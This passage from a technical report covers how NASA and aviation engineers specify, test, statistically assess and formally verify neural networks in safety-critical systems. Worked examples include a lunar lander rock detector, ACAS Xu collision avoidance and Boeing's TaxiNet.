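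In one study, researchers trained a network to identify safe ground at three sites and tested it on a fourth. About 61 percent of the pixels it marked safe were safe. When the researchers discarded its less certain answers, that figure rose to 77 percent, but the share of safe ground it found fell from 67 percent to 20 percent. The study is from 2023 and used a small dataset, so these numbers are no guide to what current networks can do. They do illustrate a problem with the specification. Engineers can state a range of sun angles in degrees, but they have no comparable unit for how much one boulder field resembles another.

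### Data requirements and a new discipline

Once pictures define part of the task, the engineers need requirements for the pictures. For the lander, five ranges of sun angle, three of slope and four of altitude make 60 combinations of conditions, which require 12,000 pictures at 200 each. Adding five levels of soil brightness raises the total to 60,000. The engineers can't cover every combination of everything that might matter.

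The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also describes training data as a specification that will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the network responding sensibly to inputs that fall between its training examples. Engineers cannot fully check this before deployment, because they would need to know every important way in which future inputs could differ from the training data.

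Data can also specify behavior that nobody wanted. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The labels may all have been correct, but the snow also predicted the answer. If the sun were on the left in every picture of the lander's rocks, the network might learn to look for shadows on the right. Paragraph 4.4.2.39 is meant to exclude this kind of unspecified behavior, but comparing the network's code with its requirements would not reveal it.

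To reduce such problems, the National Academies suggest that engineers begin with a catalog of scenarios and set data and accuracy requirements for each one. An overall error rate can hide a dangerous scenario. Suppose the lander's detector misses 0.05 percent of rocks in good light, which accounts for 99.8 percent of rocks, and 20 percent of those in deep shadow. Its overall miss rate is:

(0.998 × 0.05) + (0.002 × 20) ≈ 0.09 percent

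The detector meets the 0.1 percent limit even though it misses one rock in five in deep shadow. The National Academies found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical methods discount rare events in this way.

The National Academies' *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025) finds that safely putting machine learning into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. Machine-learning researchers often start with existing data, while safety engineers expect to write requirements before collecting any. The first research gap on the agenda is a lack of good tools for specifying data requirements and gathering data to meet them.

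This finding goes further than NASA's handbook, which places AI under existing software development processes. It is a committee's judgment, but the lander example supports it in one respect. Existing methods can handle the miss rate, the sun angle and the slope, but they offer little help in deciding which rocks to photograph or when the photographs are varied enough.

The National Academies also recommend that the verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. If separate teams arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence the requirements are valid. NASA already makes independent verifiers run their own tests of requirements that trace to hazards. For a learned detector, those tests would need new pictures, for the reason the F-15's nozzle error illustrated.

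## Test coverage and statistical testing

Testers who collect new pictures for a learned detector must still decide when they have tested enough. For ordinary code, NASA relies partly on structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Engineers can learn almost nothing about a neural network from that measure, so they depend more on statistics. Statistics can support modest claims about reliability, but not claims of the extremely high reliability that aviation requires.

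### Coverage of ordinary code

The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. NASA's strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires testing each condition, or part of a decision, by itself.

NASA's *SWE-219* illustrates this with a program that fires an emergency brake if a sensor reading is above a threshold and an override switch is off. The two conditions have four combinations:

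| Test | Reading above threshold? | Override off? | Brake should fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 4 together achieve full branch coverage, but they would not reveal that the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", because the brake would still fire in test 1 and stay off in test 4. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Comparing tests 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the sensor, and comparing tests 1 and 3 isolates the effect of the switch. Tests 2 and 3 would each expose the wrong "or".

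Test 4 is unnecessary, and the number of tests avoided grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, but MC/DC may need only 11 tests. NASA describes the measure as a compromise between rigor and effort.

NASA's *SWE-190* gives general targets for each software class. "Agreed" means that the project settles the figure with its center's engineering technical authority.

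| Measure | Class A | Class B | Classes C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 100% | 100% | Agreed |
| Decision coverage | 100% | 100% | Agreed |
| MC/DC | 100% | Agreed | Agreed |

SWE-219, which NASA added in the current revision of its engineering directive, requires 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for safety-critical components in Classes A to D, regardless of project size.

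Gaps in coverage are useful because engineers can look for the cause of each one. NASA lists four possible causes: a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code that serves no purpose, and code that developers have deactivated for now. Full coverage is weaker evidence because tests can achieve it and still miss an error. If the brake's threshold should be 50 but the programmer typed 60, tests with readings of 10 and 100 would achieve full MC/DC and pass. NASA therefore expects projects to check their tests against the requirements as well as the code.

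NASA acknowledges in its guidance that full MC/DC is extremely hard to achieve for a commercial operating system such as VxWorks, and it lets projects rely partly on the vendor's certification and the product's history. Neural networks present the opposite problem, because full coverage is easy to achieve.

### Coverage of a network

In many networks, the fixed function in each unit outputs zero if the weighted sum is below zero and otherwise outputs the sum. Every unit uses the same code for this, which contains one decision with one condition. A single picture will almost certainly produce sums below zero in some units and above zero in others, which exercises both branches. A few more tests, perhaps with a damaged image file, would cover the rest of the program.

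If engineers replaced every trained weight with a random number, the network's answers would become useless, but the tests would still cover 100 percent of the code because the code would not have changed.

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech make the same objection in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (2024). They argue that MC/DC does not fit neural networks because what matters is the input. Even perfect code coverage reveals little about how a system will respond to rare inputs.

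The handbook's substitute is to show that each component of a network affects its output. This resembles the part of MC/DC that tests each condition separately, but NASA does not define a component or say how large the effect must be. A team could set one unit's output to zero at a time and see whether any answers change. That would take a great many tests, since even a small image network has hundreds of thousands of units, according to Agogino in *AI Verification Tools*. Passing these tests also would not show that the network's answers are correct. If the solar array network mistakes glare for an open array, the units that respond to glare affect the output, so they would pass.

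The nearest established measure is neuron coverage, which researchers introduced in 2017. Harel-Canada (2019), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, defines it as the proportion of a network's neurons, or units, that the tests activate:

neuron coverage = units activated by at least one test ÷ all units

This measure does depend on the weights, but a high score is still easy to get. Suppose a network has 1,000 units with random weights, and each unit is active for about half of all pictures. After ten unrelated pictures, the chance that a given unit has never been active is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Ten pictures would therefore cover all but about one unit of this untrained network.

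Researchers have responded with finer measures. One records the range of values that each unit produced during training, divides it into equal parts, and counts how many the tests reach. If a unit's range is 0 to 10 and there are five parts, outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of them, for a score of 40 percent. Another measure counts outputs outside the training range, which may indicate unusual inputs. Versions of MC/DC test whether a change in one unit can by itself change a unit in the next layer. Experiments in *The Good and the Bad* (2022) confirmed that this kind of granularity matters when engineers assess a coverage measure.

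A fine-grained coverage measure is not necessarily good at finding faults. To test whether it is, researchers need known faults, and some use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. A measure that is good at revealing those may be no better than others at revealing the ordinary mistakes a camera makes in orbit. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. Until researchers establish that correlation, a high coverage score is poor evidence of safety, though a low one may show that a set of tests is too narrow.

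### Covering the inputs

Engineers can measure coverage of the inputs instead. NIST suggests testing all relevant combinations of input values. Engineers commonly keep the number of tests manageable by requiring every pair of values to appear together at least once.

The test conditions for the lander's rock detector were five ranges of sun angle, three of slope, four of altitude and five levels of soil brightness, which make 300 combinations. But there are only 107 pairs of conditions, such as "low sun with dark soil", and each combination contains six of them. Every pair can be covered with 25 carefully chosen combinations. At 200 pictures per combination, the project would need 5,000 pictures instead of the 60,000 for all 300.

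Testing every pair of conditions takes fewer tests than testing every combination, but it could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues note that accidents often involve several conditions together, and they cite one in which a camera failed to recognize a white truck. Engineers also have to know which conditions matter, because the tests will not include dust on the lens, for example, unless someone lists it as a parameter.

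### How many tests without a failure

Coverage of either kind leaves out how often the system fails. To estimate that, testers can run a number of independent trials drawn from the conditions of use. If a network fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* choose *n* so that a network exactly at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time:

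(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Claim about the failure rate | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trials |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million trials |
| Below 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A 95 percent confidence level means that an unacceptable network would rarely pass the test, not that this network has a 95 percent probability of being acceptable.

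Even a network whose true failure rate is half the limit has only about a 22 percent chance of passing such a test, which allows no failures. Testers can allow a few failures if they run more trials. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, they need about 47,000 trials to allow one failure and about 63,000 to allow two. They have to set the number of trials beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually accept a bad network.

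The formula applies only to independent trials, which are hard to obtain. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but neighboring frames are nearly identical and do not count as separate trials. The rock detector's limit was one miss in 1,000, so testers need 3,000 rocks without a miss, or 180,000 to support the claim separately in each of the original 60 combinations of conditions. The 12,000 pictures planned for those combinations would supply that many if each picture contained 15 rocks. But rocks in the same picture share the same light and soil, so they would provide weaker evidence than 180,000 independent trials.

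If the detector misses a rock and engineers retrain it, the earlier test results no longer apply directly, because training can change every weight. Engineers need to test the new version separately, preferably on pictures not used to find or correct the fault. The same arithmetic limits what a benchmark of a few thousand questions can show about rare failures in a language model.

### One failure in a billion hours

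Aviation's target failure rate is based on the size of its fleets. Rushby explains in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that the goal is to have no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours would accumulate 100 million hours. A flight control system that fails once in a billion hours would have about a 10 percent chance of failing somewhere in that fleet. One that fails once in a million hours would fail about 100 times.

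In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish very low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in that time, so to meet that rate it could fail on only about three in every million billion inputs.

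Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. With one copy of the system, the wait would be more than 1.1 million years. Running ten copies at once would reduce it to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight systems are expensive.

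Butler and Finelli then considered three ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The match with the figure in the table is a coincidence. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

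Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote on the output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is tiny. But to confirm that independence, experimenters would have to observe extremely rare joint failures, which is as hard as testing a single program for extremely rare failures. Independence is harder to defend for neural networks, because two networks trained on the same pictures may share gaps in what they learned.

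The third possibility, accelerated testing, works for some systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought this helped little with real-time systems such as flight controls, which need many inputs a second and use most of their computer's capacity.

The argument that testing cannot demonstrate the required reliability is sound, but it applies only to extreme targets. A detector used once per mission might need to be safe in 999 landings out of 1,000, and a project could support that claim with 3,000 realistic trials. The argument was also about ordinary software, which is used in safety-critical flight roles despite this limit. Engineers can combine its test results with structural coverage and reviews of the requirements, design and code. For a neural network, much of that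 additional evidence is missing or weak, so the safety case has to depend more on tests, which cannot provide enough evidence. A mathematical proof over all inputs could fill part of the gap.

### When tests do not resemble use

Even 30,000 successful trials support a claim only about conditions like those tested. Butler and Finelli describe reliability testing as running a system under its actual operating conditions, and their formulas assume a constant chance of failure per input, but distribution shift violates both assumptions.

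Suppose the rock detector fails on 1 in 10,000 pictures of ordinary ground and on 1 in 10 pictures of ground in deep shadow. The test pictures contain no deep shadow, but 2 percent of the pictures at the landing site do. The failure rate in use is then:

(0.98 × 0.0001) + (0.02 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0021

That is about 21 times the rate on the test pictures. (The numbers are invented.) More testing on the same kind of picture would not reveal the problem and would only make engineers more confident in the wrong rate.

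If engineers know that shadow matters, they can test shadowed pictures separately and weight the results by how often they expect shadow to occur. A test on just 50 shadowed pictures would produce about five failures, enough to expose the problem. This works only for conditions that engineers have listed in the operational design domain, because they cannot assign a weight to a condition nobody has thought of.

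Ordinary programs also fail in unexpected conditions, but a reviewer can read the code and work out what it will do with an untested input. For a network, NASA tells managers that validation must use data beyond the training and test sets. A second collection from another site or camera can reveal that the network depends on something specific to the first. It will not reveal problems with conditions missing from both collections, which might happen if both draw on the same library of lunar pictures.

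### Simulation and the search for failures

If 1,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times normal speed, they can complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. However, the resulting failure rate describes the simulated world. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits something that would make the network fail, that uncertainty matters far more than a calculated failure rate of one in a billion.

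The concern about training on simulated data also applies to testing. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) has separate sections on models of models, AI models, and the pedigree and provenance of simulations. For the rock detector, engineers could photograph a surveyed test site and simulate the same site under the same light. If the detector makes different mistakes in the two sets of pictures, the simulator needs work.

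Simulation is more convincing as a way to find failures, because engineers can check each failure they find. Random tests are inefficient for this. If a network fails in one out of 10,000 simulated landings, testers will need about 10,000 runs on average to see one failure.

NASA's Ames Research Center has a tool called AdaStress for testing systems that are too complex to verify formally and have too many possible inputs for random testing. It uses reinforcement learning and, according to Agogino, learns to test the regions where failure is most likely. For the lander, such a program might change the sun angle, altitude and slope between runs and earn a higher reward as the chosen landing spot gets closer to a rock. It should also favor likely conditions over bizarre ones, since almost any system will fail under a sufficiently strange combination. AdaStress can treat a large neural network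 as a black box, without access to its weights, and in one case study it found previously unknown failure conditions.

The search program deliberately tests conditions where the network is likely to fail, so the number of failures it finds can't be used as a failure rate. To calculate the rate, engineers also have to estimate how often each set of conditions would occur. If a dangerous region comes up in 1 landing out of 50,000 and the network fails in half the tests there, the region adds 1 failure per 100,000 landings to the overall rate. If the search finds no failures, the network may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions that cause them.

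Agogino describes the purpose of another Ames tool, System Analysis using Statistical AI (SYSAI), as finding safety envelopes and regions of failure. A safety envelope is the set of conditions under which a system stays safe. For the rock detector, it might include a sun angle of 20 degrees on flat ground but exclude the same angle on a steep slope.

The boundary of the envelope is the most informative place to test. Suppose the detector works when the sun is at 45 degrees and fails when it is at 10 degrees. Checking every tenth of a degree would take about 350 settings. Engineers could instead test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change from success to failure, and repeat. Nine settings would locate the boundary to within a tenth of a degree. Each setting needs many pictures because the detector's mistakes are partly random. The method is reliable only if there is one boundary,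 since it can miss a small region of failure inside the safe range. With several parameters, the boundary becomes a surface, and engineers need a statistical model to choose the next test.

In their report on evidence for certification, Agogino and colleagues apply SYSAI at several stages of development. They use it to analyze training and test data, examine the thresholds in requirements, locate the boundaries of safety envelopes, compare the performance of two network designs, and assess robustness. An engineer could use such a map to correct the operational design domain, for example by raising the lowest permitted sun angle from 10 degrees to 15. The map would still depend on the engineer's choice of parameters and the quality of the simulator.

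### The FAA's assessment

The most recent official assessment of these methods is *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which the FAA published in June 2026. It evaluates current verification and validation methods and explores new ones for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It concludes that engineers still don't know how to certify such systems with confidence and need better ways to manage the uncertainty in a model's behavior.

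The report covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, so it omits the past two years of research. It mainly recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and the draft aviation standard for machine learning is one attempt to supply them. It also calls for more research on how people work with AI and on monitoring systems in real time. The strategies it assesses include runtime assurance, which the F-15's floating limiter resembled, and contingency management, or planning what an aircraft will do when something fails. Both can limit the harm from failures that testers missed.

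## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Tests sample only some of the inputs a network might receive, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) argues that simulation is not enough because it evaluates only a finite number of encounters. Researchers have proved useful properties of small networks that take a few sensor readings as input. For networks that take camera images, they have had to prove narrower properties or replace the network with a statistical summary.

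### What a proof states

A proof about a network *f* needs a region *X* of inputs and a property *P* of the output:

for every input *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *P*

For the lander's rock detector, *X* could be every version of one picture in which each pixel value is within one brightness step of the original, and *P* could be that the detector still flags the rock. A color picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions, far too many to test.

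Verification tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output violates *P*. If a tool finds one, engineers can run the network on it to confirm the failure. If the tool shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

The most common property is local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network *δ*-locally robust at an input *x* if:

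for every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ ≤ *δ*, the network gives *x*′ the same label as *x*

The expression ‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. If *x* is (0.40, 0.70) and *x*′ is (0.43, 0.69), the changes are 0.03 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.03. The property covers only the neighborhood of one input. A global version compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs and limits how far their outputs may differ. The second copy doubles the number of units, and Katz and colleagues could prove the global property only for small networks.

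### A network with two units

A small example shows why such proofs are difficult. Most of the networks in this research use the function described earlier that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Engineers call it ReLU. Consider a network with one input and two units:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* from 0 to 2

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to combine the units' ranges. The first unit is between 0 and 2, and the second is between 0 and 1, so the difference is between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, or −1 and 2. The true output must lie in that range, but the upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property. It assumes the first unit can be 2 while the second is 0, which can't happen because both depend on the same *x*.

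An exact method splits the problem at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on:

- From 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- From 1 to 2, both units are on, so *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds. The proof took two cases because only the second unit could be either on or off. Each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with *n* such units may need 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

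Newer tools avoid many of the splits by trapping each undecided unit between two straight lines. For *x* from 0 to 2:

*x* − 1 ≤ ReLU(*x* − 1) ≤ *x*/2

The first unit equals *x* throughout this range. Subtracting the two lines from *x* gives *x*/2 ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ 1, which shows without a split that the output is between 0 and 1. In a larger network, the lines usually give loose bounds. The tool then adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and splits only where that fails.

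### The first proofs for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, has become the standard test case. Its designers stored its advice in a table that took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes in total, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

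Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still left gaps between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote a tool, Reluplex, that treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and lets them disagree temporarily. It corrects the disagreements one at a time and splits a unit into on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others. These are some of the ten properties they checked:

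| Property | Networks | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
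| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 networks that broke the second property tended to repeat their previous advice, which experts later decided was acceptable. The counterexample to the last property showed that one network disagreed with the original table, so the developers planned to retrain that network. When a tool finds a mismatch between a network and a property, people have to decide which one is wrong.

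Small differences in a property's wording also matter. Agogino and colleagues give an example of an ACAS Xu property that requires the advice "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is distant and slow. The first result in the table is weaker, because the score for "clear of conflict" can be below the limit while another option scores lower and becomes the advice.

Reluplex's run time depended heavily on the size of the region. At one input, it proved local robustness for *δ* = 0.01 in six seconds but needed four hours for *δ* = 0.1. Tools have since become much faster. In a 2026 competition, organizers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property, some of which had originally taken days.

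Even a network that gives sensible advice at every moment might not prevent a collision, because the danger depends on a series of decisions. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) therefore analyzed the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, and the logic that switches between them, together with the motion of the aircraft. The aircraft stayed safe in every scenario they proposed, even when its starting position was uncertain. This is closer to what a safety case needs, but it covers only five of the 45 networks and the chosen scenarios.

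### The 2023 Marabou study

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) covers a network that, unlike ACAS Xu, had no table of correct advice. It had been trained by reinforcement learning to steer around another aircraft and return to its route, and was supposed to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 meters apart. Engineers had already flown it in a controlled test with two light airplanes. The network had eight inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction.

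Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, accepted only linear constraints, but calculating an aircraft's path involves sines and cosines. Liu and colleagues therefore examined a single moment, when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 meters apart and flying at the same speed. They calculated how fast the distance would change and reduced the safety condition to a comparison of angles. For example, if the intruder is on the right and the two courses converge by 1 degree, the aircraft has to turn left by at least 1 degree in the next second to keep the distance from falling below the minimum. If the courses converge by more than 3 degrees, no permitted turn is enough, so the researchers excluded those cases.

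They tried directions to the intruder from straight ahead to directly behind, and found a violation in every one. Each time, the aircraft could have kept its distance, but the network did not turn it away sharply enough. They attributed this to training, because the simulator had rarely put the aircraft in such positions.

They also compared the network's output with the expected maneuver in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the two matched in only one. At another input point, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports some reassuring results, including that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away.

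Each counterexample describes a single moment in flight, and Liu and colleagues did not show that a flight from a normal starting position would reach it. Losing a few meters of separation is also not a collision. Still, the analysis exposed faults in a network that had already flown. Engineers could add the counterexamples to its training data, but they would then have to repeat the proofs for the retrained network.

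### SafeDNN and Prophecy

NASA's Ames Research Center carries out its own research on such proofs under the name SafeDNN, short for Safety of Deep Neural Networks. Brat, in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, lists Boeing, VMware and the FAA among the organizations that benefited from it, and describes its open-source release as still in progress. Agogino and colleagues describe several of its tools:

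- DeepSafe groups similar inputs that share a label and checks the region around each group, which covers more of the input space than checks around single points.
- DeepCert checks whether an image network copes with blur, haze and changes in contrast. These can alter every pixel by much more than the usual *δ*.
- SpaceScanner calculates bounds on how often a property holds, which is useful when a network satisfies it for most inputs but not all.

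Prophecy addresses a more basic difficulty. Suppose engineers want to prove that a network recognizes every handwritten 9. They can easily write the output property, that 9 gets the highest score, but nobody can define "all images of the digit 9" in terms of pixel values. Prophecy therefore looks for a definition inside the network:

1. It runs many pictures of 9s through the network and records which units in an inner layer are on or off.
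2. It finds a pattern that many of those pictures share.
3. A solver such as Marabou tries to prove that every input that produces the pattern receives the label 9.

In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat compares the result to a contract, in which a stated condition on the input guarantees a stated output. He adds that some of NASA's results apply only to ReLU networks.

The proof covers more than the pictures that engineers tested, but only inputs that produce the pattern. It may therefore leave out some 9s and include a smudge. The case for Prophecy is stronger with ACAS Xu, where experts had already written the properties to be proved. Researchers used Prophecy's patterns to divide computationally demanding proofs into parts that computers could solve in parallel.

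### The TaxiNet analysis

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an airplane follow the centerline of a taxiway. It takes a color picture of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 values, and estimates how far the airplane is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses the estimates to steer.

In one study, researchers used Prophecy and Marabou to check that these estimates stayed within 10 meters and 90 degrees for inputs that matched certain patterns. The limits apply only to the estimates, so a network that always estimated that the airplane was exactly on the centerline would satisfy both, even if the airplane had left the pavement.

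Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analyzed the whole system instead, including the controller and the airplane's movement. They did not try to describe the camera or prove anything about the network's weights. They replaced both with a table of how often the network is right or wrong, which engineers call a confusion matrix. They divided headings into three groups and compared the network's estimates with the truth in 11,108 pictures:

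| Actual heading | Network estimates straight | Network estimates left | Network estimates right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A second table covered five positions across the taxiway. In the model, the network's output is a random draw from the row for the airplane's true state. The controller responds to that output, the airplane moves to a new state, and the process repeats. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the airplane eventually goes more than 8 meters from the centerline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

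One possible sequence shows how this works. The airplane starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. The network gets its position right (84.2 percent) but mistakes its heading for left (30.4 percent), so the controller turns it right. The airplane is now to the right of the line and pointing right. If the network puts it on the line (33.9 percent) and again mistakes its heading for left (10.7 percent), the controller turns it right once more, past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this sequence is:

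0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.009

PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure, and a calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. Its speed doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the network is no longer in the model. The result is exact for the model, but the model has only a few positions and headings, and it treats errors in position and heading as independent. The 0.9 percent is therefore not a prediction for a real airplane.

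The result also depends on the pictures, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume are independent samples of what the camera will see. They also assume that conditions will not change, which excludes distribution shift. Even under these assumptions, the percentages are estimates. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 pictures, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.14 percent. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out errors they had not observed. They also couldn't go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

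They then added a check, based on patterns from Prophecy, that rejects any picture the network is likely to misread and takes another. About 82 percent of the pictures passed, and among those the network's accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 percent. This lowered the calculated risk of failure. The model gives every new picture the same chance of passing, but in practice the next frame may contain the same confusing shadow.

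Agogino and colleagues describe a later method that doesn't use the percentages. It analyzes the system without the network and works out which sequences of estimates would keep the airplane safe. The guarantee is absolute if the network's estimates follow one of those sequences, but engineers still have to show that the estimates meet this condition or check them during operation.

### The largest networks

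The annual competition for verification tools gives a good indication of how large a network they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems ranged from a change to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) used the same network, so the maximum size did not change between the two years. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as this network.

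The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A network's size is a poor guide to difficulty, because a change to one pixel may leave most of a huge network's units fixed on or off, while a wider range of inputs can leave many units undecided in a small network. In a separate trial on six much smaller image networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems within 1,000 seconds each. For another set of problems, researchers had to shrink vision transformers to about 70,000 weights to make them manageable.

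Verification tools are software and can give wrong answers. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished second and gave none. The organizers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

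Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and two computers can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee that these errors never affected a result. Ladner and colleagues still found no general solution for inputs very close to the boundary of a property. An aircraft developer would therefore need evidence that the proof also holds for the program running on the aircraft's computer.

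### Properties that nobody can write down

Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to state the property they want to prove. Local robustness is popular for image networks partly because engineers can state it with only a picture and a value of *δ*, without defining a rock or a runway. But the lander's designers want to know whether the detector will flag rocks it has never seen. Proving robustness in small neighborhoods around known pictures can't establish that, however many pictures they use.

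Some researchers use a second network to describe more realistic changes. They train it to add snow or fog to a picture, for example, and then try to prove that the first network's label stays the same for every picture the second can generate within set limits. This gives them a mathematically defined set of pictures to check, but the proof doesn't cover real snow that the second network doesn't reproduce.

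In January 2023, NASA published a roadmap of short-, medium- and long-term research needs for verifying autonomous aircraft operations, including those that use machine learning. Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, discussed the roadmap in a presentation that May and suggested that approval could come first for networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings as input. He said such networks could perform even the most critical functions if their developers justified the absence of unintended behavior with formal proofs, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. He did not expect complex networks to meet that standard yet.

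Cofer cites ACAS Xu as one example of a simple network. Like Goodloe, he considers vision the hardest application to verify, but he gives the networks' size as a reason, as well as the difficulty of writing their requirements.

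## Monitors, backups and human checks during operation

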